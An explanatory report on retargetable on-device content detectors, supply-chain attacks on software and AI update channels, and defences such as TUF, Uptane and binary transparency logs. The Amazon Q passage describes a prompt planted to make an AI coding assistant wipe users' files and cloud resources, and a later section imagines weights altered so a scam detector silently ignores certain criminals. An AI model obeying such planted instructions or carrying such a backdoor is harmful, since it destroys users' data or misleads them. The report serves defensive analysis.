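In November 2025, EU governments dropped the explicit duty to scan all private messages from their negotiating position on the Chat Control proposal, although critics quoted by Tsai thought the remaining rules would still pressure companies to scan voluntarily. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control negotiations* (anoni.net, 2026) reports that by late November 2026 negotiators had provisionally excluded all end-to-end encrypted content. If that exclusion remains, it removes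 the main reason for putting a detector on the device.

Meanwhile, companies may choose to keep scanning unencrypted messages. In July, the EU renewed the temporary rules that permit this, and they now run until 3 April 2028. Supporters want companies to keep looking for abuse while lawmakers work out permanent rules. Because scanning is voluntary, services that already find abuse images can continue without others being forced to weaken their encryption.

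The negotiators' remaining disputes are about whom the scanning may cover and whether it may look for new images and grooming as well as known images. Software can match known images against a list, but it needs a classifier to detect new ones and has to interpret conversations to detect grooming. Each step requires more interpretation and creates more chances to flag innocent people by mistake.

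The European Parliament wants scanning to be targeted and approved by a judge, but the Commission and the governments disagree, according to *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026). The governments' representatives were due to consider a new negotiating mandate on 2 December, and the next talks with Parliament were scheduled for 8 December. Before the December meeting, nearly 600 security and privacy researchers signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning, as Patrick Breyer, a campaigner and former member of the European Parliament, reported in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (2026).

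### How an update can change what a detector looks for

Each of these detectors would compare content with a target. The difficult and controversial part is giving software access to people's pictures or messages and the ability to act on what it finds. Once a company has installed that software, a small update can change the target.

When a system searches for items on a list, it is easy to change what it searches for. NeuralHash would have computed a code for a protest poster just as it would for an abuse image, so anyone who could add entries to its list could have searched for either. A nudity classifier is less flexible because it has only learned to recognise nudity. To block something else, the vendor would have to train another model, but it could deliver that model through the same channel and connect it to the same blocking function. Language models may need the least work, since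 a vendor can use a short written instruction to tell them to refuse a subject that their training never mentioned.

| | Apple Intelligence in China | Apple's 2021 plan | UK proposal | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Where it would run** | On the device | On the device, with a final check on Apple's servers | On the device | On companies' servers, if encrypted content stays excluded |
| **Who would set the target** | The government, through Alibaba, according to Bloomberg's sources | Child-safety organisations under at least two governments | Parliament in broad terms; the companies in detail, unless the law specifies more | EU lawmakers in broad terms; companies that choose to scan |
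| **What could widen it** | A new filter or model | New entries on the list | A new classifier or threshold | New lists or classifiers |
| **What an owner could check** | No published way | Whether the list was the same for everyone | Not yet specified | Nothing on the device |

The fear of wider use has some historical support, because content matching has already spread from one kind of material to another. Companies began matching uploads against known abuse images around 2009. In 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared list that used the same basic technique to find terrorist propaganda. They did so openly, and many people would welcome the result. This expansion does not show that a democratic government would secretly add political material to a child-safety list.

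An existing detector makes it easier for a government to censor phones, although supporters of these detectors can point out that a determined government could order a new system from scratch. A company that has never scanned its customers' photos can argue that building a scanner would be unreasonably difficult, as Apple argued about unlocking software in the San Bernardino case. A company that already has a detector would have a harder time arguing this about adding one entry to a list. Australian law distinguishes between using an existing ability and building a new one.

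The damage from changing what a detector looks for would depend on what happens after a match. A detector that only blocks pictures on the device could be used for censorship, but it would not identify the people whose pictures it blocked. A detector that reports matches could expose people to arrest. Making a blocking detector report matches would require new software that sends information off the device, and outside researchers would be more likely to notice that than a new entry on an encrypted list.

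## Hijacked updates and the limits of signing

A government normally has to go through the vendor to change the software on people's devices, but an intruder who breaks into the vendor's update channel can change it without the vendor's knowledge. The best-documented break-ins involved ordinary software, but AI models are delivered through similar channels, whose build systems, signing keys and download servers can fail in the same ways. How much a signature helps depends mostly on whether the intruder gets in before or after the vendor signs the file.

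### Tampering before the vendor signs

The American company SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that large organisations use to monitor their networks. Attackers broke into the system that automatically turns Orion's source code into updates. According to SecurityWeek, they began testing in October 2019 whether they could insert code, and sent malicious updates to customers between March and June 2020. SolarWinds signed these updates as usual. FireEye, the security company that uncovered the campaign in December 2020, found the backdoor in a component with SolarWinds' digital signature.

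Up to 18,000 of SolarWinds' 300,000 customers downloaded a hijacked update. The Record's *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack* explains that many of them never installed it, or installed it on networks with no outside connection. The attackers then broke into far fewer organisations. The US government counted roughly 100 companies and nine federal agencies, about 0.6% of those that had downloaded the update, while SolarWinds' chief executive put the number of hacked customers below 100. Reuters attributed the attack to suspected Russian hackers, and Russia denied involvement, as KSL's *IT firm at centre of global hack says fewer than 18,000 customers* reported. People whose phones install updates automatically would be less likely to escape a hijacked update than SolarWinds' customers were.

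In July 2025 someone obtained an access token with excessive permissions and used it to add text to the public source code of Amazon Q, an AI coding assistant. AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud business, explained that its release process automatically included this text in an official version. The text was an instruction for the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources, but a syntax error prevented it from running.

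SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) dates the prompt's addition to 13 July and its release to 17 July. Amazon discovered the problem on 23 July and published a clean version the next day, according to Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands*. People had installed the extension more than 964,000 times since its launch, but that total covers every version, so it doesn't show how many received the bad one. The attacker does not seem to have targeted anyone in particular. The harmful part was a few sentences of English in code that anyone could read, yet no one raised the alarm until six days after the release. An instruction added to a phone's closed software would be harder for outsiders to find.

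LiteLLM, a tool that lets developers use many companies' AI models through one interface, had a worse failure in October 2026. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, traces it to May, when the company accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool. Staff removed the file but did not revoke the key. In October an attacker used it to take control of all LiteLLM's code repositories. LiteLLM (2026) says its own release pipeline then "built, signed and published" a malicious version on 21 October.

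That version was available for about two hours on PyPI, the main website for Python software, and the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Its malware stole passwords and access keys from whoever installed it, and within hours the attacker was testing them on Amazon's cloud. LiteLLM had strengthened its defences after another compromise in March. It also required approval for releases, but this adds little security if the same stolen credentials can be used to give that approval. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers used stolen access both to submit the malicious packages and to approve them.

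### Stolen and exposed signing keys

Between June and November 2018, attackers distributed a tampered version of ASUS Live Update, a program that comes with most ASUS computers and updates their software. Tech Monitor reports that the attackers had compromised a server for the tool and delivered the tampered version through ASUS's official channel. They also had a stolen certificate that ASUS used to sign genuine files, according to SecurityWeek's *Hijacked Software Update Utility Could Have Impacted Over 1 Million ASUS Users*, so the tampered program had a valid signature. The security company Kaspersky discovered the attack in January 2019.

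Estimates of how many computers received the program vary widely. Kaspersky estimated more than a million, while CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2019-007* (2019) gave a figure of about 500,000 potentially affected. INCIBE's *ASUS tool infected by Operation ShadowHammer* cites 57,000 confirmed cases. Almost none of these computers were targets. The program compared the identifier of a computer's network adapter with a built-in list, and Kaspersky found just over 600 identifiers across the copies it collected. The program downloaded more malware if the computer matched and showed no network activity otherwise.

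Researchers had plenty of copies to analyse because the program had reached so many people who were not targets, and they could extract the list of targets from it. An attacker could also send everyone a model that misbehaved only under a chosen condition, but researchers could not simply read that condition from the weights.

In 2026, two incidents put OpenAI's signing keys at risk. On 31 March, the automated job that signs its Mac applications, including ChatGPT, downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios, a widely used software library. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes that the attackers probably did not obtain the signing certificate, but the company replaced it anyway. The job had requested a tool by a movable label instead of a fixed hash, the same weakness as requesting the "latest" version of an open-weight model. It also had no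 minimum waiting period for newly released packages.

In May, malware from another compromised library, TanStack, infected two OpenAI employees' computers and reached some of the company's source code. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the attack exposed signing keys for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android. The company found no sign that anyone had misused the keys or altered its software. After the Axios incident, it had begun introducing controls that would have blocked the download, but those two computers did not have them yet.

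Replacing a signing key takes time, even after the vendor knows about the problem. Each time, OpenAI gave users about a month to update before revoking its Mac certificates, because revoking them immediately might have made macOS block genuine copies of its applications. Apple's automated approval process, called notarisation, offered some protection in the meantime. By default, macOS blocks new software from outside Apple's store unless it has been notarised, and OpenAI arranged for Apple to reject new submissions that used the old certificates. A thief with OpenAI's key could still sign a fake ChatGPT, but Macs would refuse to run it unless the user deliberately overrode the warning.

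The TanStack attack also reached the French AI company Mistral. On the night of 11 May, malicious versions of the packages that developers use to connect to Mistral's models appeared on two public websites, each for about three hours. Mistral (2026) traced them to a developer's device and found no effect on its main infrastructure. The JavaScript packages did not work because they referred to a missing file, but the Python one collected passwords from Linux computers. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mistralai package* (2026), the Python version matched no release in Mistral's public source code, which an automatic comparison could have caught.

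### Redirected downloads

Attackers hijacked updates to Notepad++, a free text editor for Windows, without changing its source code. They compromised a server at the project's web hosting company and redirected update requests from selected users. TechRadar's *Notepad++ hit by suspected Chinese state-sponsored hackers* dates the breach from June to December 2025 and reports that the attackers exploited weak verification in the updater. A program that strictly checks signatures should reject a file supplied by the attackers, so signing is good at stopping this kind of attack. The project has since moved to another host and strengthened its checks.

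The maintainer, Don Ho, confirmed the hijacking in February 2026. The number of people who received a malicious file is unclear. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont said in December 2025 that he knew of three organisations where attackers had got in through Notepad++, according to Help Net Security's *How state-sponsored attackers hijacked Notepad++ updates*. He said the victims he had spoken to had interests in East Asia.

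The ASUS attackers sent their program to hundreds of thousands of computers to reach about 600 of them. The Notepad++ attackers sent a targeted update in the strict sense: they chose their victims before delivering anything, so other users had no malicious copy for a researcher to examine. If a vendor were compelled to send such an update, it could be about as hard for everyone else to detect, but the file would have a valid signature.

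### Names that change hands

An attacker may be able to replace a model without breaking into anything, by taking over a name its publisher has abandoned. Hugging Face identifies models by the author's name followed by the model's name. SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk* explains that when an author deletes an account, someone else can register the same name and upload a different model under the old model's name. Programs that still request the model by name then download the replacement.

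Researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found this problem and reported it to Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face. They demonstrated its effect on Google and Microsoft products but did not attack customers, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products*. Unit 42 warned that anyone who selects models by name alone is still exposed. A program that requests a fixed hash would fail to find its file instead of accepting the wrong one.

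Ordinary software has had the same problem. The JavaScript package registry npm lets publishers authorise releases from a named code repository instead of with a password. Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, reports that anyone who claimed an abandoned repository's name could publish new versions of packages still set to accept releases from it. GitHub, which owns npm, has released fixes.

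| | What failed | Who received the bad update | Who was targeted | How long it lasted | Valid signature? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SolarWinds** | The build system | Up to 18,000 customers | About 100 companies and 9 US agencies | March to June 2020 | Yes |
| **ASUS** | An update server and a signing certificate | 57,000 confirmed; estimates up to more than a million | Just over 600 known identifiers | June to November 2018 | Yes |
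| **Notepad++** | A hosting server, with weak checks in the updater | Total unclear | Selected users; one researcher knew of three affected organisations | June to December 2025 | The weak checks made a valid one unnecessary |
| **Amazon Q** | Access to the source code | Users of one official version; number unclear | No one in particular | 17 to 24 July 2025 | Official release; signature status unclear |
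| **LiteLLM** | An unrevoked key, then the release pipeline | About 49,000 downloads | Anyone who installed it | About two hours on PyPI, October 2026 | Yes |
| **Mistral's packages** | A developer's device | Number unclear | Anyone who installed them | About three hours, May 2026 | Signature status unclear |

### What a signature can and cannot prove

SolarWinds customers who checked the signature on a compromised update would have found it valid, because SolarWinds had signed that file. The check can confirm that a file matches what the vendor signed, but not that it matches what the vendor's engineers meant to release.

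A signature also doesn't show that a file is current. A model from two years ago keeps its valid signature after researchers find a flaw in it, so an attacker who controls a download server could offer the old version as if it were new. Apple's authorisation server prevents this for the operating system.

Signers can reduce the risk of key theft by not keeping a key for long. With Sigstore, a free signing system popular with open-source projects, the signer logs in with an existing account, receives a certificate that lasts about ten minutes, and discards the temporary signing key after use. LiteLLM switched to this method in November 2026. The method alone would not have stopped the October attack, because the attacker got the company's own pipeline to do the signing, and Sigstore would have issued that pipeline a genuine certificate.

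Programs that check signatures need updates too. *No, not RSA-2048*, by the software security company Chainguard, describes a flaw in Sigstore that could have let an attacker who stole a single login token keep producing valid signatures indefinitely after the ten minutes ended. Chainguard reported the problem on 22 November, and Sigstore's maintainers released fixes the same day.

The mathematics behind a signature can also have weaknesses. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They saw no immediate threat to the public, and newer standards designed to resist quantum computers are unaffected. The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model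 Testing* (2026) notes that the companies are withholding their methods. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the findings affect the signatures on any vendor's updates.

If a vendor needs a new kind of signature, it has to move its devices over before the old kind fails, because a phone uses the old signatures to verify the update that adds support for the new ones. Phones that no longer receive updates would be stuck with the weaker method.

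### The Update Framework

The Update Framework, or TUF, is a design for update systems that can survive the theft of some of their keys. Justin Samuel, Justin Cappos and two developers of the Tor anonymity network described it in 2010. TUF divides the vendor's authority among four roles, each with its own keys.

| Role | What its keys sign | What this protects against |
|---|---|---|
| **Root** | A list of every role's public keys and how many signatures each role needs | A stolen key that the vendor cannot replace |
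| **Targets** | The size and hash of each file that devices may install | A file the vendor never approved |
| **Snapshot** | The version numbers of all the lists that belong together | A mixture of old and new releases |
| **Timestamp** | A short-lived statement of which snapshot is current | A server that hides new releases |

Suppose a phone has version 7 of a model and the vendor releases version 8. The phone first looks for a newer version of the root list it shipped with. It accepts a new root list only if enough holders of the old root keys and enough holders of the new root keys have signed it. It then fetches the timestamp, which identifies the current snapshot, which in turn identifies the current targets list. Finally, it downloads the model and checks its size and hash against the targets list.

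The phone stores the version number of each list it receives and rejects any list with a lower one, so an attacker cannot bring back an old release. The snapshot stops a server from combining new base weights with an old guardrail that does not work properly with them, even if the vendor signed both files. The timestamp expires quickly, perhaps after a day, so the phone can detect that its information is out of date if a hostile server keeps repeating yesterday's answer to hide a security fix. However, the phone can't distinguish an attack from a broken server.

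The vendor can protect each key according to how much damage a thief could do with it. The timestamp key is the easiest to steal because the vendor uses it constantly and has to keep it on a connected server. A thief who had only that key could hide new updates but could not approve a malicious file. Root keys are much more powerful, but the vendor rarely needs them and can keep them offline in separate safes.

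TUF would have stopped the Notepad++ attackers, who controlled a server but would have needed approval for their files. It could have stopped the ASUS attackers if ASUS had required several targets keys and stored them separately. It would not have helped SolarWinds much, because the keyholders would have received a file from their own build system and signed it in good faith. To catch that kind of tampering, someone has to rebuild the software independently and compare the results.

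TUF's protection against old versions does not have to stop owners from choosing an older model. TUF rejects old lists, but a current list can include several versions of the same file. A vendor could list both version 7 and version 8 and let owners pick. Removing version 7 would be the vendor's choice, since TUF does not require it.

### How much several keys help

TUF lets a vendor require more than one signature for the same role. Suppose a vendor has three keys and a thief steals each with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. If devices require two signatures, the thief succeeds by stealing exactly two keys or all three:

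3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or about 0.7%.

With a single key, the risk would be 5%, about seven times as high. With three keys but only one signature required, it would rise to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

Requiring all three signatures would cut the risk to about one in 8,000, but losing any one key would prevent the vendor from releasing a security fix. If the vendor also had a 5% chance of losing each key, it would have a 14% chance of being locked out. Under the two-of-three rule, that chance would be 0.7%.

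These figures hold only if the thefts are independent. Suppose there is also a 1% chance of a single break-in that exposes all three keys. The total risk becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00725, or about 1.7%. That is more than double the earlier figure, and most of it comes from the shared weakness. The incidents of 2026 suggest that such weaknesses are common. A single attack exposed OpenAI's keys for four operating systems, and at LiteLLM an attacker could use the same stolen access to both submit and approve a release.

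Requiring three keys doesn't protect against a legal order if one company holds all of them. The company's staff can sign with as many keys as the device requires, so the government doesn't have to steal any. The risk is the chance that the company receives such an order and obeys it, however many keys it holds. Extra keys also don't help if the company's managers decide to make a harmful change themselves.

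If independent organisations in different countries held some of the keys, an order to the vendor alone would no longer be enough under the two-of-three rule, because at least one outside keyholder would also have to sign. But outsiders who signed whatever the vendor sent them would add no real protection, and they could not judge a model by reading its weights. They could more easily refuse to sign a second version of a model meant for only a few devices. Security fixes would be slower, since the vendor would have to wait for someone outside the company to sign.

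Outsiders cannot do this calculation for the models on their own phones without knowing how many keys the vendor uses and who holds them.

### Cars and published models

Uptane adapts TUF to vehicles. A modern car contains dozens of small computers from different suppliers, and two cars of the same model may need different software. Researchers at New York University, the University of Michigan and the Southwest Research Institute therefore designed it with two separate sources of authority. An image repository holds signed lists of all the software the manufacturer has approved, and its most important keys are kept offline. A director repository, which has to be online, tells each car which approved software to install.

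A computer that performs Uptane's full check installs a file only if both repositories agree on it. Someone who breaks into the director can send a car the wrong approved file, but cannot get that computer to install an unapproved one. Less powerful computers in the car may check only the director's instructions and rely on a stronger one to do the full check.

Uptane is designed to send different software to different cars, so it doesn't rule out targeted updates. But it does require a special version for one car to appear in both the image repository and the director's instructions. A manufacturer that controls both could still put it there, with or without a government order. Outsiders would notice only if they could see the repository's full contents, which a public log is meant to allow.

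The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a specification in 2025 for signing AI models shared on websites. Many models consist of dozens of files, so the publisher lists the files' hashes and signs the list. The signature goes in a separate file, so it works with any model format. Changing any listed file, whether the weights or a small file such as the template for user requests, makes verification fail.

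Publishers can sign with a long-lived key, a company certificate or Sigstore, but users still have to know whose signature to expect. If someone takes over an abandoned Hugging Face name and signs a malicious model, the signature will still be valid for the new owner's key. The specification also lacks TUF's protection against old versions, so users can't tell from the signature on a 2025 model that the publisher withdrew it in 2026.

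### Has anyone replaced an on-device model this way?

None of these incidents shows an intruder replacing a vendor's on-device model. SolarWinds, ASUS and Notepad++ users received malicious programs. At LiteLLM and Mistral, attackers altered software that developers use to reach AI models. OpenAI found no altered software. The Amazon Q incident comes closest, because the attacker tried to change what an AI assistant would do, but the weights stayed the same and the attacker's instruction never ran.

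One reason may be that an attacker who controls an update channel can usually send a malicious program instead, which can steal passwords or take over the computer directly. Altered weights can only change what the model outputs, so the damage depends on what people or other software do with those outputs. Altering weights would make more sense if the vendor protected model files less well than programs, or if the attacker wanted to influence people without being noticed.

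An attack of that kind would also be harder to discover. The attackers in these cases left suspicious network traffic, stolen credentials or code that an analyst could read. If a scam detector had learned to ignore one group of criminals, the only sign would be some missing warnings, and its owner would probably assume the model had made a mistake.

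## Public logs of released software

An owner can't tell from a valid signature whether other phones received the same file. To find out, the owner needs a list of everything the vendor has released and some assurance that everyone else sees the same list. Binary transparency means recording every released software file in a transparency log, a public list that the vendor can add to but where nobody can remove or alter an entry unnoticed. Google's *Evolving Verifiable Trust*, which announced logs for the company's Android apps in 2026, calls a signature "a certificate of origin" and binary transparency "a certificate of intent". The log is supposed to show that the vendor meant to release this exact file to the public.

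### How a log exposes an unlisted file

When the vendor finishes an update, it computes the file's hash and adds it to the log, usually with the file's name and version. Anyone with a copy of the file can compute the hash again and check that the log contains it. The phone could do this before installing the update, or a researcher could do it afterwards. People called monitors read the new entries and check that no old ones have disappeared.

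If a thief steals the signing key and sends a tampered app to one phone, the signature will be valid, but a check against the log on that phone will fail unless the thief has also logged the app. Logging it leaves a lasting entry that the vendor and everyone else can find. Google publishes log entries through a separate process from signing, so someone with only the signing key could not add one. That separation would have helped against the ASUS attackers, who had a stolen certificate, but less at LiteLLM, where the attacker took over the release pipeline and could probably have used it to add a log entry too.

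### Merkle trees

Downloading a whole log to check one file would be slow. The list of entries in Google's first log for Android apps is more than 200 megabytes. Transparency logs avoid the full download with a Merkle tree, which condenses the list into a single hash called the root.

Take a log with four entries, A, B, C and D. The log's software first hashes each entry, giving *h*(A), *h*(B), *h*(C) and *h*(D). It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and finally does the same with the two results:

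*h*(AB) = *H*(*h*(A), *h*(B))

*h*(CD) = *H*(*h*(C), *h*(D))

root = *H*(*h*(AB), *h*(CD))

Any change to entry B changes *h*(B), which changes *h*(AB), which changes the root. The log's operator signs the root together with the number of entries and publishes the result as a checkpoint. Anyone who keeps a checkpoint can detect a later change to any entry it covers.

An inclusion proof shows that one entry is in the tree. To check C, a phone computes *h*(C) from its own copy of the file and needs only *h*(D) and *h*(AB) from the log. It combines *h*(C) with *h*(D) to get *h*(CD), then combines *h*(AB) with *h*(CD) and compares the result with the root in the checkpoint. If they match, C is in the log. A server can't make a missing entry pass by inventing hashes, because it would have to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

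A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. If the vendor adds entries E and F to a four-entry log, the new root is *H*(old root, *h*(EF)). Someone who saved the old root needs only *h*(EF) to compute the new one. If the result matches the vendor's new root, the first four entries are unchanged and in the same order. The same method works for other log sizes, but may require several hashes.

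These proofs stay small because each level of the tree halves the number of hashes. Google says the final size of its first app log was 1,797,152 entries. That is less than 2^21 (2,097,152), so an inclusion proof needs at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes at 32 bytes each. A log twice as long would need one more hash. The proof's size doesn't depend on the size of the logged file, so a log could cover the 4-gigabyte Gemini Nano model as easily as a small app.

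### Split views and witnesses

Both proofs cover only the tree that the phone was shown, so a log's operator could keep two trees, which is called a split view. The public tree would contain the normal releases, while a second, sent only to the victim, would also contain a tampered file. The victim's phone would find the file in its tree, and every later consistency proof would pass as long as the operator kept extending that false tree. Monitors checking the public tree would see nothing wrong. An attacker who steals the log's signing key can also create a split view without the operator's knowledge.

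Witnesses make it much harder for a log operator to show some phones a tree that conflicts with the public one. A witness is an independent party that checks and co-signs a log's checkpoints. It keeps the last checkpoint it signed and requires a consistency proof before it signs the next, so an honest witness that has signed the public tree won't sign a conflicting one. Phones can then reject any checkpoint that lacks enough witness signatures.

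The number of signatures a phone should require depends on how many witnesses might be dishonest. If there are *n* witnesses and a phone requires *k* signatures, two conflicting checkpoints need 2*k* signatures in total, so at least 2*k* − *n* witnesses must have signed both. With 15 witnesses and 8 required signatures, one dishonest witness could be enough for a split view. Requiring 12 signatures would raise that to nine dishonest witnesses, but phones could not verify new releases whenever four or more witnesses were offline.

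A witness checks only that new entries are added to a log without changing or removing old ones. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that a witness for a log of device software could not tell whether an entry was legitimate. Monitors who know the software have to judge that. This lets one witness serve many unrelated logs, but it also means that a malicious update can appear in a log that passes every witness's checks.

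### From website certificates to compelled updates

The idea of public logs comes from the web. A browser checks that a website is real by verifying that a certificate authority has signed the site's certificate. Browsers trust hundreds of these authorities, and any of them can issue a certificate for any site, so an attacker needs to compromise only one. Hackers compromised the authorities DigiNotar and Comodo and impersonated popular websites.

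Certificate Transparency puts these certificates in public logs, so a site's owner can look for any they did not request. The specification quoted in IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* (2025) says browsers were eventually meant to reject unlisted certificates, which would force authorities to log all of them. *WAIT* (2021), a paper on protecting web applications, notes that the logs help victims discover fraudulent certificates but do not prevent their use. Even so, Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page* says the logs have greatly reduced the number of wrongly issued certificates. HTTP Toolkit's *Android 17 enables certificate transparency, and breaks custom CAs* (2026) reported in September that Android 17 enables Certificate Transparency too.

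In *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015) warned that governments seeking access to personal devices might "coerce or bribe vendors to sign and send compromised updates to particular users". They thought Certificate Transparency was too weak against such an opponent. Browsers usually checked the logs only after accepting a certificate, which left time for an attack. Someone who controlled the victim's internet connection could block access to honest logs. An attacker who stole or coerced signatures from one certificate authority and two logs could defeat the system.

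With CoSi, the vendor sends each proposed update to a large group of witnesses before release and attaches their combined signature to it. A phone can check this signature offline, so blocking its connection to the log does not prevent the check. Thousands of ordinary signatures would be slow to collect and check, so CoSi merges the witnesses' signatures into one of roughly 100 bytes. In tests, it gathered signatures from about 8,000 simulated witnesses in around two seconds.

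Syta and colleagues did not expect witnesses to recognise every bad update, but a witness could check that each version number had only one official file and refuse to sign a second. This rule would block a targeted update to software that is identical on every phone. It would need some adjustment for on-device models, since vendors have ordinary reasons to make several variants of the same version.

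Two projects in 2017 applied logs to Linux software. In *Contour*, Al-Bassam and Meiklejohn (2017) used the Bitcoin network as the log and tested their system on the packages of Debian, a version of Linux. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) proposed a log designed specifically to counter targeted backdoors. Every installed program would have source code that an auditor could read. A test on two years of real updates found many anomalies, including missing source code. None of these was an attack, but nobody could have audited the programs whose source was missing.

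### Google's logs for Android

Google launched its log for Pixel phones in October 2021, according to The Hacker News (2026). It covers the operating system images that Google publishes for the Pixel 6 and later models, as Google's developer page for *Pixel Binary Transparency* explains. Each entry consists of the build's identifying name and a hash that represents the whole operating system.

On 4 May 2026 Google extended the logs to its Android apps and to system modules, the parts of Android that it can update without replacing the whole operating system (Android Authority's *Google's got a new tool for making sure your phone is running* (2026)). Google promises to log apps released after 1 May. Help Net Security's *Google expands Android Binary Transparency to counter supply chain attacks* notes that an app last updated before then won't appear, so a missing entry for an old app is not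 evidence of tampering.

Each entry in the app log contains the SHA-256 hash of the app file, a label for the type of hash, the app's package name, and its version number. Google's *Android Mainline Modules Transparency* describes nearly identical entries for system modules. The entries do not include the file itself, a description of what changed, or the devices the file is meant for.

Google had earlier started a smaller log for some of its system services. In December 2025 it accidentally logged a test package that it never meant to release. According to Google's *Errata*, the entry will stay permanently because nobody can rewrite the log. Google presents this as proof that "no one can hide malicious entries, either".

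Google's public log contained an official-looking entry for a file that Google had no intention of releasing. The entry's survival is good evidence that Google isn't quietly removing entries, but it can't rule out a split view, in which someone else is shown a different version of the log. The entry also weakens the idea that a log entry is a "certificate of intent". An entry proves only that something with access to Google's release process, possibly a faulty script or an intruder, added a hash.

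### Who checks the entries

Probably nobody checks the apps on an ordinary Android phone against the public log. Google's instructions require the owner to turn on a developer setting, connect the phone to a computer, install several programming tools and copy the app's files across. The owner then has to hash every file and run a program that requests an inclusion proof for each one. Google's example is Google Play services, which runs in the background on most Android phones and consisted of 11 files on the phone in the example. A script can check all the apps on a phone at once, but it still needs the computer and the tools.

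Google does not expect many owners to check their phones against the Pixel log. *Pixel Binary Transparency*, its blog post about the log, says most will never need to, because the phone already verifies the signature and hash of its operating system each time it starts. But those checks would accept a tampered system signed with Google's real key, which is the case the log was built for.

Google's *Android Firmware Transparency Log 1.0* describes storing an inclusion proof on the phone alongside the operating system, so that the phone itself can check the proof during an update and at every start, without an internet connection. A manufacturer could include proofs from several logs in different countries, which would make it harder for one government to control them all. Google recommended showing the owner a warning if the check failed. The instructions for the current logs describe only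 checks that people start themselves.

### Are the logs independently witnessed?

Google's own texts are inconsistent about whether its logs are independently witnessed. *Binaries Under Doormats*, a post by davek, who worked on the 2026 announcement, describes Google's production software for Android as tied to an "independently witnessed" log. Yet in November 2026, Google's documentation for both the app log and the module log still described joining a public network of witnesses as a plan. In the meantime, Google encouraged outsiders to monitor the logs and report any tampering.

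The claim fits the older Pixel log better. Google's technical page for that log says third parties actively check that it only grows, and transparency.dev lists Android Binary Transparency among the logs monitored by OmniWitness, an early witness network. It is less clear how independent that network was, because TrustFabric, the team that developed it, works at Google. TrustFabric also makes ArmoredWitness, a small device for running a witness, and has placed 15 with custodians. The custodians are separate people, but transparency.dev acknowledges that the whole network relies on one team's reputation and needs more independent operators.

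The witness network that the newer logs are supposed to join was still being built in 2026. In April Google was running test witnesses and still preparing one for real use. An outside operator was at a similar stage in June, according to the page for IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* service. During the third quarter Google replaced its first app and module logs with new ones in a standard format, which may make witnessing easier, though Google doesn't give that as the reason.

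This evidence suggests that outsiders have checked the Pixel log for some time, while the app and module logs had no documented network of witnesses as of November. Witnesses may have started co-signing those logs before Google updated its documentation. But until phones or checking tools require the witnesses' signatures, anyone with the log's key can still present a split view. An intruder would have to steal both that key and the app-signing key. Google already has both, so witnesses matter most when a government has ordered the company to act against a customer.

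### Do the logs cover model weights?

Google documents three kinds of log, which cover operating system images, app files and system modules. If a model comes inside one of those files, the log covers its weights, because the hash is computed from the whole file and would change if any weight did. Gemini Nano's weights are too large and change too often to be included this way, so AICore downloads them separately through its companion app, Private Compute Services. Google's published descriptions of the logs do not mention such downloads. The Chinese version of Google's overview page, *二進位檔透明化* ("binary transparency"), was updated on 9 November 2026 and still gave apps, the operating system and firmware as its examples.

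A check on AICore's app file would therefore confirm that the program is an official Google release, but it would pass regardless of which weights the program had loaded. In its announcement, Google cites AI features as one reason the integrity of Android software matters more than before, but the logs it announced don't cover the weights, which largely determine how those features behave.

Another log may cover the weights. Google's *Private Compute Services* (2021), the description in the companion app's public code repository, describes the Protected Download feature as a way to download "resources" and verify them with a binary transparency log. This is the closest thing to a logged model update in Google's published material. If Gemini Nano uses this feature and outsiders can read the log, a model file sent to just one phone would leave a trace.

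The same description lists plain HTTP download as another method and gives "updated ML models" as an example of what features can fetch that way. It doesn't mention a log for this method. So the repository shows that Google has built both a logged route and an unlogged one, and it associates models with the unlogged one. This doesn't establish which route Gemini Nano uses, because the list is short and may be older than AICore's current behaviour. Google has not said which route AICore uses for base weights or adapters, where Protected Download's log is, whether the public can read it, or whether anyone witnesses it.

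The companion app gives some protection of a different kind by removing identifying information when it fetches model updates, according to Google's description on APKMirror's *What's new in Private Compute Services 1.0.release.927227020*. This would make it harder for a server to send a special file to a particular person's phone. The server could still distinguish phones by their network addresses, unless something else hides those too.

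Google's documentation of its Android logs doesn't cover the component updater in desktop Chrome. Users who know where to find the files can compare hashes with each other, but they have no official list to check them against.

| What an update can change | Does a log that Google documents cover it? |
|---|---|
| The operating system on a Pixel 6 or later | Yes |
| Google's Android apps, presumably including the AICore program | Yes, if released after 1 May 2026 |
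| System modules updated through Google Play | Yes |
| Gemini Nano's weights and adapters on Android | Not these logs; Protected Download may use another |
| Gemini Nano's weights and adapters in desktop Chrome | No log documented |
| Settings that an app fetches from a server | No |

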